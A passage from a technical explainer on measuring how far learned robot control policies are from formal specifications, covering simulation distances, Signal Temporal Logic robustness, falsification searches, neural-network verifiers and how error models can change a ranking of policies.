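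The verifier also needs the equations of both systems. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) instead trains its network on sampled trajectories and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Its algorithm tracks a "compression set", a subset of the samples that is enough to reproduce the certificate. If this set is small, the certificate holds for most of the samples without depending on them, which is evidence that it will hold for new trajectories too. The guarantee covers new trajectories drawn in the same way as the samples, whereas Player 1 in a simulation game would look for the rare trajectory on which the certificate fails.

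## Obtaining a distance for a learned policy

A simulation game needs an explicit list of states and transitions, which a trained neural network doesn't have. The network takes a reading of the environment and returns an action, and whether that action breaks the specification also depends on what the environment does. To obtain a distance, an engineer must therefore build a transition system from the policy and its environment together, then choose an error model and compute the distance exactly, bound it, or estimate it from runs.

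### Joining the policy and its environment

The specification uses symbols such as "move" and "check", while the environment has positions, speeds and voltages. A labelling function connects the two. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that maps each state to the set of basic statements true there, such as that the robot is in the break room. In the simulation game the labels belong to transitions, so we can give each transition the label of the state it leads to.

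The labelling can change the distance. Suppose a simulator records ten states per second and one move of the battery robot takes three seconds. If every state recorded during the move gets the label b, a single move produces thirty b's in a row, and S1 counts ten errors. The engineer should therefore produce a label only when a move or a check is complete.

A state of the joined system consists of the environment's state and the contents of the policy's memory, if it has one. A deterministic policy fixes the action in each state, so Player 1 makes only the environment's choices.

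Suppose a policy for the battery robot reads the charge and outputs a score. If the score is positive the robot moves, and otherwise it checks the battery, which also recharges it. After a check, the policy always makes two moves. The charge is then usually low and the policy checks, but in warm weather the reading stays high and the policy makes a third move. After three moves the reading is always below 30, and the policy checks. The joined system has four states, numbered by the moves since the last check:

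| State | Next label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 1 |
| 1 | b | 2 |
| 2 | a in cold weather, b in warm weather | 0 or 3 |
| 3 | a | 0 |

Player 1 controls the weather but not the policy. His best strategy is to keep the weather warm forever, which makes the robot repeat bbba, as I4 does. The correctness distance is then 1/4 if Player 2 may put wrong labels on transitions.

This exact computation is rarely possible for a real robot. If an engineer describes a drone's state with 12 numbers and divides the range of each into ten intervals, the model has 10¹² cells. Manganaris and colleagues note that methods based on such discrete models support the widest variety of specifications, but that the models grow too fast and seldom represent a robot's environment accurately.

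### Which way each shortcut errs

A verifier can't run the network on infinitely many readings, so it computes bounds on the output over a whole interval. Suppose the policy's scores for readings from 0 to 30 are all negative, but the verifier can only prove that they lie between −2 and 0.1. It can't rule out a fourth move, so the engineer has to add a b-loop to state 3. Player 1 can now move forever, and the distance rises to 1/3. This is an upper bound on the true distance, because an over-approximation can only add moves for Player 1. If the verifier splits the interval at 15 and proves that the scores are below −0.8 in one half and below −0.1 in the other, the engineer can remove the loop, and the bound returns to 1/4.

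For the coverage distance, the result is a lower bound instead, because Player 2 moves in the implementation and the extra transitions help her. Both bounds hold only for the environment in the model. If the real robot meets conditions that the model leaves out, its correctness distance may exceed the upper bound.

Recorded runs, by contrast, underestimate the distance, because they contain only some of the moves open to Player 1. Suppose the weather is warm in one cycle out of ten. The robot then makes one error in every 31 steps, a rate of about 0.03, although the worst case is 1/4. To get a valid lower bound, the engineer has to find the way for the specification to match the whole run with the fewest errors, because a worse match would include errors that Player 2 could have avoided.

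Even this isn't enough for the limit average, because no finite number of errors affects it. The engineer needs a loop, which is a stretch of the run that ends in the joined state where it began, and the environment must be free to repeat it. In the example, a single warm cycle is such a loop and raises the lower bound from 0 to 1/4. Continuous states almost never recur exactly, so for most robots it is more honest to report the number of errors over a fixed number of steps.

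The rate of 0.03 estimates the expected share of errors under the weather in which the robot drove. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average share of errors over 1,000 independent runs of equal length lies within 0.043 of its expected value with 95% confidence. This does not bound the worst case, however many runs are used.

The tolerance radius of a policy is the stability radius when the policy stays fixed and only the environment changes. A failure at distance 0.2 from the normal environment shows that the radius is at most 0.2. Showing that it is at least 0.1 requires a proof that covers every change smaller than 0.1.

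| Evidence | Correctness distance | Tolerance radius |
|---|---|---|
| proof that uses an over-approximation | upper bound | lower bound |
| failure that the environment can repeat | lower bound | upper bound |
| search that finds no failure | no bound | no bound |

### Signal Temporal Logic and its robustness value

For cars, aircraft and other systems with continuous states, engineers often write the specification in Signal Temporal Logic (STL). Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities. It combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can carry time limits. For a car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, the formula is

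always (|y| < C₁ and |v| < C₂),

where y is the car's sideways position, v its speed, and C₁ and C₂ are the limits.

Every formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. The value of |y| < C₁ at one moment is C₁ − |y|. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. A negative result means the run violates the formula.

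Suppose the limits are 2 metres and 3 metres per second, and the car comes within 0.2 metres of the first and 0.1 metres per second of the second. The robustness value is 0.1. If we measure the speed in kilometres per hour, the second margin becomes 0.36 and the value becomes 0.2. Changing the units can change the size of the value but not its sign, so an engineer should scale the quantities before comparing values.

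The robustness value differs from the robustness distance in that it belongs to a single run and higher is better. Like the point-wise trace distance, the robustness value of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment. A car that crosses the boundary once by 5 centimetres has the same value as one that drives 5 centimetres outside it all day. A correctness distance with the limit average would distinguish the two.

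The main use of the value is falsification, the search for a run that violates the specification. A drop in the value from 0.4 to 0.1 shows that the search is getting closer to a failure, which a yes-or-no result can't show. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition in which eight tools took part, most of them guided by such values. In one task, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, and the tools look for an input that drives it out of this range. The organisers recheck every submitted input, so a confirmed failure doesn't depend on trust in the tool.

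### Searching for the smallest harmful change

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies falsification to tolerance. Its policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. The real environment always differs somewhat from the simulator, and the paper describes the difference with a list of parameters δ, such as wind strength. The normal environment has parameters δ₀.

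A policy tolerates δ if every run that is possible under δ has a robustness value of at least 0. Its tolerance is the set of all such δ. This criterion is strict because a single violating run, however improbable, rules out δ. Whether a policy tolerates one δ doesn't depend on any other δ, so there is always a single largest tolerated set. This differs from the extra transitions discussed earlier, which can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone.

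Computing the whole set would require a proof for every δ, which Zhang and colleagues consider intractable for a neural network in a random environment with unknown equations. They look instead for the violating δ with the smallest distance from δ₀. The search has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a set of parameters.
2. The lower layer simulates the policy under these parameters and searches for the run with the lowest robustness value.
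3. The upper layer uses this value and the distance from δ₀ to choose the next proposals.

Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws a batch of candidates and then concentrates the next batch around the best ones.

Existing falsification tools can do the same job in one layer by treating the parameters as additional inputs and minimising the sum of the distance and the robustness value. But minimising this sum can select a larger change than is needed to break the rule. For example, a change at distance 0.15 that barely breaks the rule, with a robustness value of −0.01, has a sum of 0.14. A change at distance 0.25 with a robustness value of −0.3 has a sum of −0.05, so the search selects it instead.

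The study also tests a two-layer search that uses the similarity between the worst run under δ and the worst run under normal conditions as an additional hint. This is based on the assumption that a policy has adapted too closely to its training environment and will soon fail where its behaviour starts to look different. In CarRun, the task with the two boundaries, δ multiplies the car's responses to steering and speed commands, with normal values of 20 and 0.5. Two candidates had almost equal distances from normal (0.190 and 0.184) and robustness values (0.130 and 0.125). Their similarities to the normal worst run were 0.900 and 0.995, so the hint directs the search towards the first, which is less similar.

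Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times on six systems. The one-layer search had 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer searches had the same total, with 100 proposals in the upper layer and 100 simulations for each. These are the distances of the smallest violating changes:

| System | What can change | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart) | masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
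| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle (drive in a circle between walls) | force, speed and steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | speed and steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | car's mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | rates of inflow and outflow | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

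Every number in a row is an upper bound on the same radius, so an engineer can use the smallest. For CarRun, the radius is at most 0.156. The hint led to smaller changes in four systems and larger ones in the other two.

The LunarLander row is a good reason not to trust a search that finds no failures. In three runs, the one-layer search used up to 30,000 simulations and found no failure, although there was one at a distance of 0.020. The two-layer searches can also miss failures within a proposal, because they stop testing it after 100 simulations. If those simulations were random draws, a policy that fails in 3% of all runs would pass all 100 about one time in 20. A directed search should do better, but nobody can say by how much without knowing where the failures are.

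The distances aren't comparable between systems either, because the study normalises each system's parameters separately. They therefore don't show that the lander is more fragile than the car. Judging by the two CarRun candidates, the study divided changes in steering by about 30 and changes in speed response by about 0.6. If only the steering response changed, a distance of 0.156 would then correspond to a value of about 15.3 or 24.7 instead of 20. If the ranges used for normalising were twice as wide, the same failure would have a distance of 0.078.

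The table also compares search methods rather than policies. For four of the systems, the benchmark includes both a conventional controller and a trained one, but the table has only one row of results per system. An engineer comparing two policies would have to run the same search on both, with the same ranges and budget, and would still have only two upper bounds. If the bounds are 0.10 and 0.15, the second may be higher only because that policy's failure is harder to find.

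A lower bound needs a proof. *VeRecycle* (2025) starts from a policy with a certificate that it reaches its goal and avoids danger with at least a given probability. When the environment changes in a known region, for example because someone spills water on part of the floor, the method calculates the probability that the old certificate still guarantees, whatever the new behaviour in that region is. Because this probability must hold for any new behaviour, it may be lower than one derived from the actual behaviour of the wet floor.

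### How large a policy a verifier can handle

Proofs about a policy and its environment are still limited to small networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, one of the strongest current methods. CLIPPER starts with a box that contains all initial states and computes a box that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. It computes these boxes by bounding both the network and the environment's equations between linear functions. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a state variable or of a neuron's input and bounds each part separately. If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the unsafe states in the box.

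They tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 edition of the competition, in its category for neural controllers. In four of them the requirement is false. These are the results for the other eight:

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | proved in 0.5 s |
| Stabilising a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | proved in 0.7 s |
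| Steering a unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | proved in 79 s |
| Controlling a rigid body's attitude | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | proved in 3.5 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | proved in 865 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | proved in 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | inconclusive |

The networks for which a proof succeeded have between 100 and 500 hidden neurons, but size isn't the only obstacle. The controllers for the rigid body and the quadrotor have hidden layers of the same size, yet the proof succeeds for the rigid body, which has 6 state variables, and fails for the quadrotor, which has 12. Training also affects how long a proof takes. CLIPPER took an eighth as long on the navigation policy trained to withstand adversarial disturbances as on the ordinary one, and CORA took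 7 seconds instead of 265. CLIPPER solved every task that any other tool in the comparison solved.

All these proofs concern equations that advance in fixed time steps, and none covers more than 50 steps. Bounding a long-run distance therefore needs a further argument. If, for example, the box at step 40 lies inside the box at step 30, the ten steps between them can serve as a loop that covers all later behaviour. An engineer can then list the possible labels for each box and let Player 1 choose among them. By the argument for over-approximations, the value of this game bounds the correctness distance from above. This construction follows from the definitions, but Akinwande and colleagues don't carry it out.

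Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method that bounds the STL robustness value more directly, by combining the policy, the environment and the formula into one large network. The network takes an initial state and returns the robustness value of the resulting run, so a tool for ordinary neural networks can check whether any initial state gives a negative value. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to put control problems into a form that one such tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts. The tool computes bounds for many parts of the state space in parallel on graphics processors.

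Verification can also work backwards from unsafe states. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute a set that contains every state from which the system might reach an unsafe state. If no initial state is in this set, the policy is safe. They combine this with the forward calculation, because each can succeed where the other is too imprecise. They note that industry relies widely on sampling, which scales better than either calculation but gives no formal guarantee.

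The policies in today's most capable robots are far larger than those in the table. Manganaris and colleagues report that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise-linear neurons, while modern policies increasingly use transformers or diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Researchers have begun to verify such networks, but current tools can rarely analyse them. An engineer can search these policies for failures and estimate their error rates, but neither method gives an upper bound on the correctness distance. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can give probabilistic bounds, but they assume that new runs resemble the recorded ones. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this assumption.

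That paper treats direct verification of its planner networks, which have millions of neurons, as intractable. Instead, a small controller follows each path the planner proposes, and a verifier proves how the controller behaves for a whole range of starting states. An engineer could label the region around the path where the robot is certain to stay, and so bound the number of errors along the path. She would need a new bound for each path the planner proposes.

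## Judging whether a ranking of policies by distance can be trusted

An engineer can rank policies by their distance from the specification and deploy the one with the smallest distance. But the ranking depends on the error model and on whether the distance measures the worst case or the average, and changing either can put a different policy first. If the policies were trained to minimize the distance, a low value may only mean that training found a loophole in the error model.

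### Three policies and four orders

Suppose three policies drive the battery robot, with S1 as the specification:

- A repeats three moves and one check (bbba).
- B repeats five moves and one check (bbbbba).
- C repeats two moves and one check (bba), which S1 permits, but makes one extra move in 1% of its cycles.

Here are four ways to score them:

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
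| worst case, counting wrong labels | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | B, then A and C |
| expected share of errors, counting wrong labels | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.0033 | C, B, A |
| worst case, counting surplus moves | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | A and C, then B |
| probability of ten cycles without an error | 0 | 0 | 0.904 | C, then A and B |

B ranks first in the top row because its five moves count as one wrong label, just as A's three moves do, and its cycle is longer. If we count surplus moves instead, B makes three errors in every six steps and ranks last.

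C ties with A in the worst case because Player 1 can add the extra move in every cycle, which turns C into A. On average, a cycle of C has 0.01 errors and 3.01 steps, so its expected error rate is 0.0033. The cause of the extra move determines which value matters. If a wheel slips at random, the average is a fair description. If warm weather causes the move, as in the previous section, C may behave like A for a whole summer. When the extra move occurs in a fraction p of cycles, the expected error rate is p/(3 + p), and C stays ahead of B until p exceeds 60%.

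The last row is closest to what many training methods use. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) defines the aim of specification-guided learning as finding the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. A and B tie at 0 on this measure because neither ever completes a clean cycle, so it can't be used to judge which is closer to being correct. The probability also depends on the length of the test. C's falls from 0.904 for ten cycles to 0.37 for 100 and about 0.00004 for 1,000.

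When measures disagree like this, the engineer can report several of them and rely only on the comparisons where they agree. This leaves the ranking incomplete, but a complete ranking would hide the disagreement. C scores at least as well as A on all four measures and much better on two, so she can prefer C to A. Whether B is better than A depends on the error model, and she has to settle that by finding out what a surplus move does to the robot.

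### The expected distance as an average reward

The expected error rate in the second row is an average reward with the sign reversed, once we fix the policy, the probabilities in the environment, and a deterministic rule that selects the state in which the specification resumes after an error.

Let x be the joint state of the policy and its environment, and let s be the state of the specification. In each step, the joined system moves to a new state x′ and produces a label. If the specification permits this label in s, it takes the matching transition and the cost c is 0. Otherwise, the rule selects its next state and c is 1. The next pair (x′, s′) depends only on the current pair and on chance, so the pairs form a Markov chain. If we give the policy a reward of −c in each step, its long-run average reward is

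J = −lim (as n → ∞) of E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] / n.

If the chain settles into fixed long-run shares, this equals

J = −Σ μ(x, s) · p(x, s),

where μ(x, s) is the share of time the system spends in the pair (x, s) and p(x, s) is the probability that the next step is an error. For policy C, x is the number of moves since the last check:

| Moves since the last check | State of S1 | Share of time | Probability of an error in the next step |
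|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3322 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3322 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3322 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0033 | 0 |

Only the third row contributes, and 0.3322 · 0.01 gives the 0.0033 from before.

Specification-guided training already uses a similar product. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) pairs each state of the environment with the part of the formula the run still has to satisfy, and notes that in a random environment the formula must be checked against the label of the state the system reached, not the one it left. The learner also needs to see the specification's state, because the right action for the battery robot depends on how many moves it has made since the last check.

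The simulation game replaces the environment's probabilities in this calculation with an opponent, which raises C's value from 0.0033 to 1/4. It also replaces the fixed rule with Player 2, who looks for the best way to match the run. The second change makes no difference for S1, since Player 2 can't do better than to accept every legal move and resume in state 0 after an error. It does matter for the lift, whose specification has to commit to "up" or "down" before the passenger presses a button. If passengers press "down" 90% of the time, the same lift and passengers give an expected error rate of 0.45 under a rule that always prepares for "up", and 0.05 under one that always prepares for "down". A published error rate therefore needs to come with the rule used to calculate it, or with a proof that no other rule does better.

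An engineer who doesn't need the worst case could write a reward function instead of using a distance. One advantage of the distance is that its penalties come from a specification that other people can read and check. Manganaris and colleagues mention reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing what its designer wanted, as one of the problems that lead researchers to formal specifications. But if the engineer converts the specification into a number and trains a policy on it, the error model can bring the same problem back.

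### Training on the distance

Suppose a training program starts with policy A and changes the number of moves between checks by one at a time. It keeps a change if the correctness distance falls. With wrong labels as the errors, the distances are:

| Moves between checks | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 2/7 |

From three moves, a step in either direction improves the score. If the program tries two moves, it finds a correct policy. If it tries four, it continues to five and stops there, because four and six both score worse. It has then turned A into B, and the score has improved from 1/4 to 1/6, although the robot now makes three surplus moves in each cycle instead of one.

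A program that searched all policies would still find a correct one, since no other policy has a lower distance than 0. But in practice the distance is rarely the only objective. Suppose the robot also earns a reward for the share of time it spends moving, and the engineer subtracts half the distance from it. For each error model, the total is:

| Moves between checks | Share of time moving | Total with wrong labels | Total with surplus moves |
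|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| never checks | 1 | 0.833 | 0.500 |

Even a perfect optimiser chooses the robot that never checks its battery if the distance is based on wrong labels, but it chooses the correct robot if the distance is based on surplus moves. The engineer could repair the first reward by raising the distance's weight from 1/2 to above 1, whereas surplus moves need only a weight above 1/3. She can calculate these thresholds for a robot with three states, but for a large policy she would probably learn that the weight was too low only from the policy's behaviour.

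Training can need a measure of progress as well as the yes-or-no result. Bacchiani trained policies on a grid where the agent must visit colours in a given order and avoid bombs. A reward given only at the end, for satisfying the formula, produced no satisfying policy in 28 attempts, even with up to two million training episodes. When he added intermediate rewards for getting closer to satisfaction, all 28 attempts succeeded.

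His intermediate rewards can't create a new loophole. Each state has a "potential" Φ, and each step pays the change in potential. Over a run of H steps, these payments add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}) = Φ_H − Φ₀.

The intermediate potentials cancel. Since all successful runs end with the same potential and all failed runs end with the same lower one, the expected total rises only if the policy's probability of success rises. A and B would earn the same total, so training would not favor either. Penalties for individual errors don't cancel. The argument requires runs that end, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that operates indefinitely.

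### Correct policies that tie at zero

The correctness distance gives every correct policy a 0. This is a bigger problem for good policies than for bad ones, since an engineer who has trained ten policies that all obey S1 learns nothing further from it. The coverage and robustness distances do separate correct policies, but they may not favour the useful ones. Let D be a policy that repeats two moves and one check without ever making an extra move. S1 allows no policy to move more often than this. Its values below follow from the definitions:

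| Policy | Correctness | Coverage | Robustness | Largest share of time moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 (only checks) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| I2 (at most one move between checks) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| D (always two moves, then a check) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S1 itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

D has the worst possible coverage distance because Player 1 can repeat *aab*, which S1 permits, while D does the opposite at every step. The useless I1 gets a better value because Player 1 could contradict it at every step only by moving forever, which S1 doesn't allow. Any policy with a single run gets a coverage distance of 1 against S1 unless it sometimes checks the battery at least three times in a row. Coverage thus penalises a policy for having only one run, and training normally produces such policies.

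The robustness distance seems a better way to break ties between policies that do the same job, such as two that deliver equally many parcels, because a policy that tolerates more errors is preferable if everything else is equal. But it can't replace a measure of the job itself. D does well with a distance of 1/3, because an error during its two moves can only turn a move into a check, so Player 2 has to forbid errors only in the third step. I1 also gets 1/3, and S1, which leaves both actions open whenever it can, gets the worst value. In this example, the share of time spent moving measures the job, and it puts D ahead of I1 and I2.

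### Rules that never take effect

I1 and D also differ in how they satisfy the specification. S1 requires the next step after two moves in a row to be a check. D follows this rule in every cycle. I1 never makes two moves in a row, so the rule never applies to it, and verification researchers say that I1 satisfies the rule vacuously.

Bacchiani's audit examines how often this happens in reinforcement learning. To test a rule, he replaces the required response with something impossible and checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the specification. If it would, the run's success did not depend on the response. A policy's vacuity is the share of its successful runs for which this is true.

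He trained policies in small grid worlds with three kinds of reward: the task's own reward, a reward paid only for satisfying the formula, and the version with intermediate rewards. The learner kept a table of values for every state and action, so he could compare its result with the exact optimum. Most experiments used 50 random seeds for each reward.

In the world called FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. One route to the goal crosses both squares and another avoids the activation square, and both take eight moves. Policies that use either route satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task reward. Bacchiani compared each policy's vacuity with the average of other policies that had nearly the same success probability and task reward:

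| Training reward | Difference in vacuity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| only for satisfying the formula | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| with intermediate rewards | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
| task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |

Policies trained only to satisfy the formula tended to avoid the activation square, while those trained with intermediate rewards tended to use the route on which the reset mattered. A table of success probabilities would show no difference between the two groups. In a taxi world, where a maintenance warning creates a duty to visit a certain location, every policy avoided the warning whatever its reward, so the duty was satisfied only vacuously.

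The only evidence that the training reward can affect vacuity among equally successful policies comes from FrozenLake. Bacchiani repeated that experiment with a second learning algorithm and with rewards ten times larger and smaller, but only on one small map. In an office world, the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, and each order went unused in about half of the policies, regardless of the reward. For large neural networks, Bacchiani would have to estimate vacuity from samples, so the comparisons would be statistical rather than exact.

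Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that exercises the rule, or to retrain towards it, because the other policy has not shown how it behaves when the rule applies. The advice to retrain goes too far in some cases, since a taxi that never triggers a maintenance warning may be better than one that triggers it and then responds correctly. He also suggests adding tests that force the triggering condition, which avoids this problem because the engineer can see whether the policy would obey the rule without encouraging it to trigger the condition.

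The test also has a graded version for S1. If a check were impossible after two moves, the rule would forbid two moves in a row, and the resulting specification would be the same as I2. I1 and I2 have distance 0 from this stricter specification, so both satisfy the original rule vacuously. D makes one error in every three steps, so its distance is 1/3, which shows that it relies on the check.

These distances also show what happens when someone changes the specification during training. Ambadkar and colleagues present a program that tightens a specification when a learned policy succeeds too rarely. For example, it can exclude a trap from the region that a robot should pass through on its way to a goal. Every run that satisfies the tighter version also satisfies the original, so a success still counts. But a ranking by distance can change:

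| Policy | Distance from S1 | Distance from the stricter specification |
|---|---|---|
| A (bbba) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B (bbbbba) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| D (bba) | 0 | 1/3 |

D is correct according to S1, but it ranks behind A when we measure distances from the stricter specification. If the original specification simulates the stricter one, then by the triangle inequality a policy's distance from the stricter one is an upper bound on its distance from the original. We can't rank two policies from upper bounds alone, so the engineer should recompute the distances from the specification she cares about.

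A good score doesn't show that training on the specification caused the good behaviour, either. Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, training again and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of this. If some policy satisfies the stricter rule with certainty, it is optimal for both versions, and any difference may depend only on which of several equally good policies the learner found. Of the 4,526 parts that someone might weaken in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed even his preliminary checks. A test works if the two rules exclude each other. When he trained one group of policies to visit the activation square and another to avoid it, every policy learned its rule, and the two groups behaved clearly differently.

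### Selecting designs by distance

A brief literature search found no published study that ranks learned policies by simulation distance, but one may exist. The nearest precedent is *Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications*, in which Černý and colleagues automatically construct the implementation that minimizes the largest distance from any of several conflicting specifications. Their work on interfaces also used distances to choose among existing components.

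The program builds a game in which Player 1 chooses the inputs and Player 2 chooses the outputs. Every move has a separate cost for each specification. A finite-memory strategy for Player 2 is an implementation, and the program searches for one that keeps all the average costs below a given limit. By raising and lowering the limit, it gets as close to the optimum as the engineer wants. For a fixed number of specifications, deciding whether some implementation meets a set of limits is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

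For two conflicting specifications and a constant penalty for each wrong label, Černý and colleagues prove that some implementation is always closer to both specifications than δ, the smaller of the two distances between them. Their implementation follows one specification for a long stretch, then the other for an equally long stretch, and keeps alternating. It violates each specification only about half the time, so both distances are close to δ/2 or lower. This guarantee is useful, but the average does not reflect how long each stretch of violations lasts. A scheduler that neglects one process for a year and the other for the next year can score the same as one that alternates every second.

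Changing the penalties for different errors can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of two processes that request a shared resource, one scheduler always prefers Process 1 and another alternates its grants even when there are no requests. If the penalty is 2 per step for a delayed grant and 1 for an unnecessary one, the first scheduler's largest distance is 2 and the alternating scheduler's is 1, so the alternating scheduler ranks higher. If the penalties are 1 and 10, the largest distances are 1 and 10, and the scheduler that prefers Process 1 ranks higher.

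In another example, the program designs a code for sending three bits over a channel that flips at most one transmitted bit. Each transmitted bit beyond the third costs e. An error in the first, second or third decoded bit costs 4d, 2d or d, because the first bit is the most important. Černý and colleagues tried three pairs of prices and got a different design each time. From the costs they report, we can calculate the larger of the two costs for every design at every pair of prices:

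| Design | e = 1, d = 100 | e = 10, d = 10 | e = 100, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| six bits, corrects every flip | **3** | 30 | 300 |
| five bits, protects only the first bit | 200 | **20** | 200 |
| three bits, no protection | 400 | 40 | **4** |

The smallest value in each column is in bold. Among these three designs, the five-bit code is best as long as d is between 0.5 and 1.5 times e. An engineer can use this range more easily than a single ranking, because she may not know the exact penalty for a wrong bit but may be confident that it lies within the range.

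These dependencies are the main reason to fix the error model before anyone computes a distance. Otherwise, someone who prefers policy B can choose wrong labels as the errors, and someone who prefers A can choose surplus moves. A model fixed in advance can still be wrong, but the engineer can test it on invented policies whose order is obvious, such as robots with three, four and five moves between checks. The wrong-label model fails this test because it ranks the three in reverse order.

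The precedent also leaves out a difficulty that every ranking of learned policies has. Černý and colleagues work with small, fully known finite-state machines, in case studies they describe as demonstrations of principle. Their distances have no sampling error, and no learner could exploit them.

### Questions to ask about a ranking

Someone who receives a ranking of policies by distance can work through these questions:

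1. Which specification do the distances refer to? If training used a tightened version, ask for the distances from the original.
2. What counts as an error, and where does the specification resume after one? Ask for the scores of a few invented policies whose order is obvious. If the scores put them in the wrong order, don't use the ranking.
3. When did someone choose the error model and its prices? Look for a record that predates the results, and ask over what range of prices the order stays the same.
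4. Does the distance describe the worst case or an average? For a worst case, ask whether the real environment can repeat the harmful event indefinitely. For an average, ask under what conditions the policies ran and whether those conditions will last.
5. Is each number exact, a bound or an estimate? Bounds settle the order of two policies only if their ranges don't overlap, and a search for failures, as in the tolerance study, gives a bound on one side only.
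6. How much data is behind each estimate? In 100 cycles, policy C shows no error at all with a probability of 37%. It takes about 300 cycles to see at least one error with a probability of 95%.
7. Did anyone train the policies on this distance, or pick the best of many candidates by it? If so, score them again on new runs and with an error model that played no part in training. B falls from first place to last as soon as surplus moves count.
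8. What is the best value that any policy could reach in this environment? In one of Bacchiani's worlds, chance limits the probability of success to 0.5, so a policy that scores 0.5 there has no room for improvement.
9. What separates the policies that score 0? Ask how well each one does its job, and test it in situations where the rules apply.
10. Which pairs of policies keep their order under every reasonable measure? For A, B and C, the four measures agree only that C is at least as good as A.
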